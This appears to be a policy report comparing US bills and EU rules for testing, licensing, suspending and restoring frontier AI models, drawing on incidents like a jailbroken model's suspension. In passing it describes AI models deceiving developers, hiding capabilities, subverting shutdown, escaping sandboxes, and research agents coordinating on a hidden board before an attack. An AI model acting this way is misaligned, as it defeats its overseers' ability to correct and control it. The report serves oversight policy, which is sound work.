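In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). They kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the license. A developer would have to test its model and notify the government before release but would not need approval, though a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department could prohibit the release. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, presented the new review office as a partner that would help industry defend its models against misuse.

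The office would design a standard evaluation, and the developer would run it and submit the results. A Senate-confirmed under secretary could then choose whether to open a review, which would have to finish within 90 days of the office accepting the developer's notice. The under secretary could prohibit the release after finding "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and would have to notify the developer within five days of completing the review.

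The evaluation would measure how much a model raises these risks above what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. This baseline would have weakened Anthropic's defense that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, because only models that were not covered, such as those trained with less computing power, would count in the comparison.

The bill appears to let a developer release a model if the office never opens a review or misses its deadline. It makes releasing a prohibited model illegal but does not require developers to wait for the office to finish a review, although the Commerce Secretary could issue regulations on timing. Once the office has prohibited a model, a missed deadline would leave the prohibition in place, because nothing in the bill ends it automatically.

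Of the Senate texts from 2023 to 2025, only this one has a procedure for getting a blocked model to market. The under secretary would have to explain the prohibition and give whatever technical feedback seemed appropriate. The developer could then request another review and submit new material, and the office would have to give that review priority over other work and finish it within 90 days. The developer could also ask the Secretary of Commerce to review the decision, which could take another 90 days. Two full reviews with their notices could last 190 days, not counting the time to repair the model. Fable 5 returned to service 19 days after its shutdown, although Anthropic had no guarantee of that.

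The procedure applies to models that the office has blocked before release, and the bill does not expressly let the office review a model already on sale. If a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 came to light after release, it is unclear whether the office could suspend the model. The bill also does not settle whether a repaired version would count as a new release and need a new notice.

The office could not act on most behavioral failures because the bill bars it from requiring tests for anything other than the listed risks. A model that deceived its developer would pass unless the deception related to weapons or hacking.

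Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Romney and his colleagues introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote.

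### A duty to take part in tests

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed another bill in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It uses the same 10^26 threshold but puts the Energy Department in charge. Developers would have to take part in a testing program and hand over what the department asked for, which could include source code, training data and the model's weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The Romney bill caps the penalty at $1 million a day.

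Department testers would try jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expected in the real world. They would also look for behavioral failures, including "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as deceiving human designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Loss of control, another category, includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that wrote two paragraphs when its operator asked for one. A definition this broad does little harm when officials are only gathering data, but a regulator could not sensibly use it to take models off the market.

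The bill does not give the department that power. It sets no pass mark, so a model could do badly on every test and still be released as long as its developer had cooperated. The developer would receive a report on the risks that testers had found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them. A company that stopped cooperating might have to withdraw its model, whether or not the model was safe, until it cooperated again. This is the bill's closest equivalent to suspending a model and returning it to service.

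The bill also sets no deadline for testing. A developer must "participate in the program", but the bill does not specify whether that means finishing the tests. If the department decided that it did, it could hold up a release indefinitely without ever finding the model dangerous. *Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate AI developers, but argues that the duty to supply information and the penalty for refusing amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme". It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which would make long waits more likely.

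Hawley and Blumenthal describe the program as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements, and would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The table compares the proposals made between 2023 and 2025.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Reviewer | Deadline and default rule | Penalty | Suspension and return |
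|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Any effort above a set level of capability | New US or global agency | None | Loss of license | Agency could withdraw a license; no route back |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | None | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits; no amounts | No rules |
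| Romney framework, April 2024 | Developers of certain models above 10^26 operations | Undecided, with four options | None | None | No rules |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Same threshold | New office in the Commerce Department | 90 days for an optional review; the developer may apparently release if the office does nothing | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day | New review and appeal for models blocked before release; no express power over models on sale |
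| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Any model above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No testing deadline; effect of delay unclear | At least $1 million a day | No rules for models that test badly |

Altman and the two frameworks would have required a license before release, but the two bills would not. The Romney bill would instead require developers to notify the government and let officials block a model, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in tests. Neither bill would let officials block a model for deceiving its developer, although the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have them test for deception. The MONITOR Act of 2026 went back to requiring approval before release.

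### The AI Safety Board bill

In 2026 three Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* links the bill to AI executives' alarm about rogue agents and voters' anxiety about AI. Warner had already introduced the more modest Secure AI Development Act in July, which combined a framework for testing models before release with voluntary incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

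A duty to give access before release ensures that someone outside the company sees the model before the public does, and gives officials time to warn the developer or prepare defenses. It is not a license unless the government can also refuse release. Without that power, a developer that has provided access for 45 days has met its duty, whatever the reviewers found.

An access period can still delay a model's return to service. If the 45 days started again for every repaired version, a fault that took a week to fix would keep a model off the market for more than seven weeks. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have been unavailable for more than twice as long as it was. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a shorter period for repairs that change only a safeguard.

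Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to the bill in September, blocking its sponsor's attempt to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. One objection is enough to stop a bill under that procedure, so the episode shows little about how many senators would support the bill. Cruz was also taking part in talks on a different bill, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators' draft included a power to block models. Warner said he would keep pushing for the blocked bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His party won the midterms and will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

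### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go beyond licensing and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across most fields. Unlike a licensing system, the ban would give developers no way to win approval by presenting evidence to a regulator, so a prohibited system would never return to service.

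The dispute would then be about which systems the ban covers. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill defines superintelligence but does not ban it. The bill would have the Energy Department prepare options for dealing with it, including nationalization. To meet the definition, a system would have to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that someone could easily modify to have all these traits would also meet it. If a ban used that definition, a developer could not return a system to service by adding filters or training it to hold back, as long as someone could easily undo the change.

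## An approval agency modeled on the drug regulator

The Senate proposals mostly leave open what evidence a developer would have to provide. People who want a fuller system often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for a similar regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of releasing AI on a large scale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that most such comparisons have been vague metaphors. Carpenter, a Harvard professor, has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell set out the conditions that the FDA's method depends on and check whether frontier AI meets them.

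### How the FDA approves a drug

A company first tests a candidate drug on animals. Before giving the drug to people in a trial, it must apply to the FDA. The trial can begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but the agency can still stop it later with an order called a clinical hold.

Trials usually have three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in people who do not have the disease. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, and phase III is normally the largest. Each trial has endpoints, which are outcomes the company commits in advance to measuring, such as survival after five years. The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a cancer trial might measure tumor growth instead of survival.

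The company then submits a new drug application, a huge file of trial results and manufacturing data. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, and a priority review, for drugs that would greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition, in about six. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market, whereas a company may start a trial if the FDA does nothing. Under the 1938 law that introduced premarket review, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not act in time. Congress changed that only in 1962. The American AI Security Act is closer to the 1938 rule, since a missed deadline would free the developer to release its model.

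The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the label lists along with doses and warnings. After approval, it inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Companies are slow to do the follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies. A regulator that let a suspended AI model return in exchange for promises could face similar delays, because the developer would already have its model back in service.

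### Why a veto produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them.

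Left alone, a company stops testing once it is confident enough to launch. A regulator that can veto the launch usually wants more confidence than that, so the company has to test for longer. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that its model misbehaves in fewer than 1 run in 100. It needs about 300 runs without misbehavior, if the runs are independent and typical of real use. If the regulator insists on fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000. Without the regulator's requirement, nobody would have produced the evidence from the extra runs. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval also comes from such experiments, not from the agency's decision.

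Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company wants the FDA's goodwill for its next application. AI developers would probably feel this pressure more strongly, since customers move to newer models within months. That would make a developer reluctant to challenge an unfair suspension by the agency that would review its next model.

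*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examines what AI policy could borrow from the FDA. One lesson is to act early, since ordinary enforcement often begins long after the harm, as the institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out. Another is that regulation can teach outsiders about an industry. Much of the drug business was opaque until the FDA required companies to study their products and document the results.

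An approval process also builds the regulator's expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper, applies the FDA's methods to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In an interview about the paper for Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, one of its writers argued that requiring approval gives officials valuable information before a risk has spread, and that the FDA built its own expertise this way.

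Approval also gives users a reason to trust a product they can't test themselves. The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, whereas the public learned CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 only from Anthropic. A published review would have given customers an account from someone other than the seller, and would also have helped Anthropic if the company was right about the jailbreak.

### Fitting a model into the process

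Each stage of drug approval has a rough equivalent in the life of a frontier model.

| FDA stage | Closest equivalent for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin trials | License to train a model or begin testing it | A thief has little use for an unfinished drug but can run a stolen model at once |
| Phases I to III | The developer's own tests, then release to a short list of users | The FDA follows trials as they happen; AI developers mostly choose what to disclose |
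| New drug application | File of test results and safeguards | Developers' documentation is inconsistent and incomplete |
| Review in about ten or six months | Decision on release | Developers replace models much faster than drug companies replace drugs |
| Label | Permitted uses and customers, required safeguards | Doctors and insurers help police how people use drugs; AI has no established equivalent |
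| Duties after approval | Incident reports and monitoring | The developer can keep changing the model |

The first row raises the question of when a license should begin to apply. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) thought that only the highest-risk AI activities warranted licensing, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They distinguished a license to deploy a model, which resembles licensing in other dangerous industries, from a license to develop one. They thought a development license might complement a deployment license because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. The Hugging Face break-in is another reason to license development, since a deployment license would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model.

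A harder problem is that a model, unlike a drug molecule, can change after approval. A developer can retrain it, change its filters or connect it to new software, and customers can modify it too. Carpenter and Ezell find it unclear when such a change creates a new product that needs its own approval. The changes also make evidence harder to combine. Reports from thousands of patients can be pooled because they all took the same drug, but two reports about a model may concern systems that behave differently. For example, ChatGPT's instructions and software could make OpenAI's model far less likely to attack than it would be without them.

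How an agency reviews changes matters most when a model has been suspended, because repairing the model changes it. Reviewing every change in full would delay even small repairs, but if no change needed review, a developer could retrain an approved model and sell something the agency had never examined. The FDA already faces a similar problem with medical software. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that it had approved over 800 devices that use AI by May 2024. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, has drafted a bill that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). An AI agency could work similarly, with a quick check for a new filter and a longer one for retraining. Having approved the original model, it would already have test results to compare with those of the repaired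 version.

A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease in particular patients, while a general-purpose model has countless uses. The experts the AI Now Institute convened for *FDA for AI* (2024) concluded that the FDA's approach fits AI applications best and that foundation models may pose intractable problems. A regulator can test how well an application reads X-rays, for example, but the company selling it may have bought the underlying model from someone else and may lack the information to test the application thoroughly.

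A model's many uses also make its benefits hard to judge. The FDA can approve a toxic cancer drug because the drug prolongs lives. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that a regulator has to evaluate safety and efficacy together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk. A regulator that looked only at risk would have no principled reason to accept any, and it would see no harm in keeping a suspended model off the market. But no trial could add up the benefits of a model that people use for everything from homework to chip design. An AI agency would probably have to compare a new model with those already on sale and ask what danger it adds.

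Carpenter and Ezell also worry about enforcement. A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret, partly because insurers pay only for recognized products. Training a frontier model usually takes a large data center, so the companies that rent out computing power may notice it, but this check will become less reliable if training gets cheaper. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging here, since European rules were once weaker than American ones but moved toward the American standard.

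### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Carpenter and Ezell argue that perhaps the most important obstacle to a drug-style agency is that nobody can yet measure the risk of AI the way doctors measure the risk of a drug. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors know how to detect the damage and what it leads to. Trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. Catastrophic harm from AI has no established indicators of this kind. Regulators cannot assign probabilities to some of the dangers they can list, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

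Developers and officials rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests regulators run on financial firms. Testers tend to examine scenarios people have already imagined, and the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. ExploitGym had a similar limit, since it was not designed to measure the agents' most alarming behavior.

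Carpenter and Ezell reply that the FDA did not begin with good measurements either. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over most new ones. Premarket review came in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as statistics and clinical trials developed. Surrogate endpoints came later, from the agency's own experience. An AI regulator could likewise start with reporting and testing duties and add a veto once the tests were good enough. *Certified Safe*, which favors approval regulation, also lists seven preparatory steps, three of them urgent, to take before an agency applies the system to frontier models.

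This reply convincingly argues that measurement can improve, but the case for learning gradually is weaker for the catastrophes that are the main reason to license frontier models. Crises pushed drug law forward, including a poisonous medicine that killed about 100 Americans in 1937, and society could survive those mistakes and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms might leave conditions that are hard to escape, which would be a reason to start with strict rules.

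The objection is also weaker for some risks than for others. A tester can run a model thousands of times at modest cost and without endangering patients, so an agency could limit how often a jailbreak may work or an agent may leave its sandbox. But AI testers choose the tasks themselves, whereas a drug trial enrolls people who resemble the eventual patients. Three thousand clean runs are weak evidence about a situation that none of them included. An agency could therefore set credible standards for known jailbreaks and known kinds of misbehavior, but would have to rely on judgment for a general loss of control.

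### Who wants such an agency

In late September 2026, Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a plan for a federal agency that would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays CNBC's account of a summary Khanna provided. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, write safety rules and set testing standards. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. This would help with a weakness Carpenter and Ezell identify, that regulators may see only what a developer chooses to show them. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

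Khanna's plan gives much more weight to model behavior than the Romney bill did. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Khanna said he had based the plan on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from AI executives.

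Jayapal's charter framework would also require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the FDA's process, by contrast, companies run the trials and the agency checks them. Government testing would make it harder to hide a bad result, but the new authority would need staff and computers, which Jayapal would fund with charter fees.

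Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed a more limited requirement. Their American AI Security Act would generally require a developer to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deploying a model, MeriTalk reported. The requirement would lapse if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups cannot replace government reviewers because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

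The White House has repeatedly rejected the idea. In July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In September David Sacks told a G20 meeting that an "FDA for AI" would be "a disaster" (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). He said drugs and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies introduce new models every two months.

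Sacks's comparison overstates the delay, because a drug spends most of those years in human trials, and testing a model takes much less time. But at the pace he describes, even a six-month priority review would span three generations of models. An AI agency would need much shorter deadlines than the FDA's and enough staff to meet them.

Republican leaders in Congress have sided with the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. That is enough to pass a licensing bill in the House, but short of the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and far short of the two-thirds needed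 in each chamber to override a Trump veto.

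## Free release with a government power to stop a model

Some lawmakers oppose an agency that approves models the way drugs are approved, but still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. They would let developers release models without permission and give officials a narrow power to halt one, with the decision open to court review. Most releases would go ahead without delay, and the government could still act on faults that come to light only after release. The main drawback is that people may already be using the model before the government acts.

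The most detailed bill of this kind is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four cosponsors, two from each party. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the attack in a press release from Trahan's office, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Obernolte and another cosponsor, Scott Franklin, had signed the June letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick who would decide whether Fable 5 could return, and the bill covers much of what that letter asked.

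### What developers would still have to do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a frontier model without waiting for approval, but it would have to publish a report on the model's risks and restrictions by the day of release. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Operating a frontier model without registering would be illegal. But the under secretary would have no stated grounds for refusing a registration, so registration would not work as a license.

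The bill does license the inspectors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would each have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It could see unredacted records, including those on models the developer used only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

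The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but the incentive is weaker because each developer would choose its own verifier and verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

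### When the Secretary could stop a model

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user.

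The power would apply to any company that had trained a frontier model or begun to train one, whatever its revenue. The Secretary could halt development and internal use as well as release, so an order could cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face trouble. An order could also be partial, such as one that bars certain customers or uses, or allows access only with a particular safeguard in place.

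An order would normally also cover any version the developer made by changing the model's weights, and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by retraining a suspended model and releasing it under a new name. The Secretary would have to lift the order or exempt the repaired version.

The process would have several deadlines.

| Step | What the Secretary needs | Time limit |
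|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing, if the developer requests one within 10 days | "Adequate evidence" for the order | Decision within 30 days of the request |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons | Lapses after 90 days |
| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time, with no limit on renewals |
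| Developer's request to lift the order | Written reasons for any refusal | Decision within 14 days |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. In that case the developer would get the chance to fix it promptly afterwards.

The default rule favors the developer. If the Secretary failed to decide on a hearing in time, he could not issue a final order, and the provisional order would lapse on day 45. He could then issue another provisional order only if the facts had materially changed. An order could last 135 days, after which he could renew it repeatedly if he found each time that the danger still existed.

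The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing, though the standard, "adequate evidence," is probably not demanding. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well below "more likely than not."

A company that violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

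### How a suspended model would return

The Secretary's order would have to include the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer met the criteria or the activity no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground protects a developer if the criteria turn out to be stricter than the danger requires.

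This is a large improvement on the June suspension, when Commerce published no criteria. The bill still leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion, because it does not require the criteria to be measurable. The Secretary could require that "the model no longer evades monitoring" instead of setting a maximum rate of escapes in a named set of tests, and a developer could not then tell when it had done enough.

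The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed, so developers could learn over time what kind of evidence had worked. They would learn less about what had failed, because he would not have to publish provisional orders or refusals. Congress would receive every order within three days.

The verifiers could provide evidence of a repair. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident, or to check whether a developer had made recommended repairs. But the bill does not make that assessment a condition of lifting an order, and it applies only to the largest developers.

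A model could also return to service without being repaired. The Secretary could suspend a model even if nobody knew how to fix it, but he would have to justify each renewal of the order. If he could not show that the danger remained, the order would lapse, even if the developer could not show that the danger was gone. This matters less for a dangerous capability, because testers can usually demonstrate it again. But a tendency to deceive may not appear in the next round of tests, and the model would then go back on sale because the evidence was inconclusive.

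### Failures that developers must report but officials cannot act on

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report loss of control of a model, or deception by it, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Deception would have to be reported only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, though the risk would not have to be imminent.

The under secretary would have to review the report and could order one of the largest developers to undergo a new assessment. The verifier could then recommend repairs, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the repairs, although the under secretary could write rules that require corrective action in some circumstances. To restrict or suspend the model, the Secretary would still need to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or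 $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how wide that gap could be. If OpenAI had treated the agents' message board as loss of control when its responders found it on June 27, its report would have reached the Commerce Department by about June 30, 11 days before the attack began. But the Secretary could hardly have found that messages on an internal server threatened to cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might also have reported nothing, since the bill does not define loss of control and the company's staff had seen no need to stop the run.

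After the attack the Secretary would have had a stronger case, though not an obvious one. The known losses were far below $1 billion, so he would have had to argue that the same agents might do much more damage next time.

People who think a stop power is too weak can point to the failures they worry about most. A disposition to deceive is easiest to deal with early, before the model is widely used, when it is least likely to look imminently catastrophic. In June a safety group objected that an early draft by Obernolte and Trahan did too little to counter "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Evidence of such failures may also get harder to collect. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of all frontier developers, told AP that as models grow more powerful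 it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

Widely used models will probably deceive someone now and then. If the threshold were low enough for any such incident to justify a suspension, the Secretary could suspend almost any model and would have to choose which. The sponsors could instead lower the threshold only for lighter orders. After a reported deception, for example, the Secretary might be able to require extra monitoring or a pause in new uses, while a full suspension would still require an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill allows lighter orders but requires the same finding for all orders.

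### One official's power

The opposite worry is that the bill gives too much power to one person. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule him. The Commerce Department would hold any hearing, and the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. A final order would need an assessment only if he had already published methods that applied to the case, and the bill does not require him to publish any.

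Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A suspension as short as Fable 5's could therefore again end without a court ruling. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and not merely because the judge thought the Secretary was probably wrong.

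These objections are more pressing because of who holds the office. Lau and colleagues reported in December that House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. An investigation is not proof that they did. But a Secretary with a stake in the AI industry, or a grudge against one developer, could badly damage a company in 45 days.

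The bill's sponsors tried to stop the government from going around the process. The bill would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used another law to do so.

That protection depends on the reason the official gives. Lutnick's June export-control order cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models. A future Secretary who gave the same reason could argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply and issue an order with no expiry date or hearing. The developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The sponsors could fix this by extending the Act to any order that takes a frontier model away from the public for safety or security reasons.

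### Anthropic's proposal: a judge decides

Anthropic, the only company to have had a commercial frontier model suspended in this way, wants a court to decide whether to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that the company's representatives were pitching a draft bill to lawmakers in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

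The casualty and damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, a shorter list than in the House bill. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

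A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to be pursuing a political quarrel with a developer, and the government would have to present its evidence before the model went offline. But judges rarely know much about AI and would depend on experts from the two sides. Going to court need not cause much delay, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. To return the model to service, a developer would presumably take its evidence of repair to the same judge, since a party bound by an ordinary injunction can ask the judge to change or end it when circumstances change.

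The draft suits Anthropic's interests because it would rule out another order like the one in June. It would also override certain state laws, including some in California. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft shares the House bill's main gap: a model that had deceived its developer would stay on sale unless the government could connect the deception to an imminent disaster.

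### The Senate talks: the company provides proof

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated over a separate bill with Republicans Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and John Thune, the majority leader. The senators discussed the power to block models and a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist.

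Under a duty of care, developers could still release models without permission, but if the Secretary asked, they, rather than the government, would have to show whether their precautions were reasonable. That could help with behavioral failures, because an official could ask about a reported deception by a model well before it threatened a catastrophe. Much would depend on what the Secretary could do if the evidence was poor. If the Secretary could only sue for damages, the model would stay on sale during the lawsuit.

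Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by the end of the month Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and no committee would act before the election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

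### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has a law of this type. Under its AI Act, developers can release general-purpose models without approval, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

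The Commission can request documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may restrict a model where "necessary and appropriate", without having to find an imminent catastrophe. The AI Act's introductory text lists problems of control and alignment with human intent among the systemic risks. A model that repeatedly deceived its developer could therefore be grounds for action in Europe, but only for filing a report under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission has a weaker basis for acting on a model that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act mostly concerns models on the European market.

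The Act's rules on returning a model to service are much less detailed. They set no expiry date for a restriction, no deadline for reviewing one and no requirement to write down the conditions for lifting it. They also do not specify who lifts it. Presumably the Commission would, since it made the request, and it could at least test the repaired model directly.

The closest thing to written conditions comes from the formal dialogue that the Commission may open with a developer before asking for a measure. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The developer would then know what it had to do, mostly because it had proposed the terms itself. This resembles the bargaining that ended the Fable 5 suspension, except that the Commission can enforce the commitments.

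### Where the American bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these bills. House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action by September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

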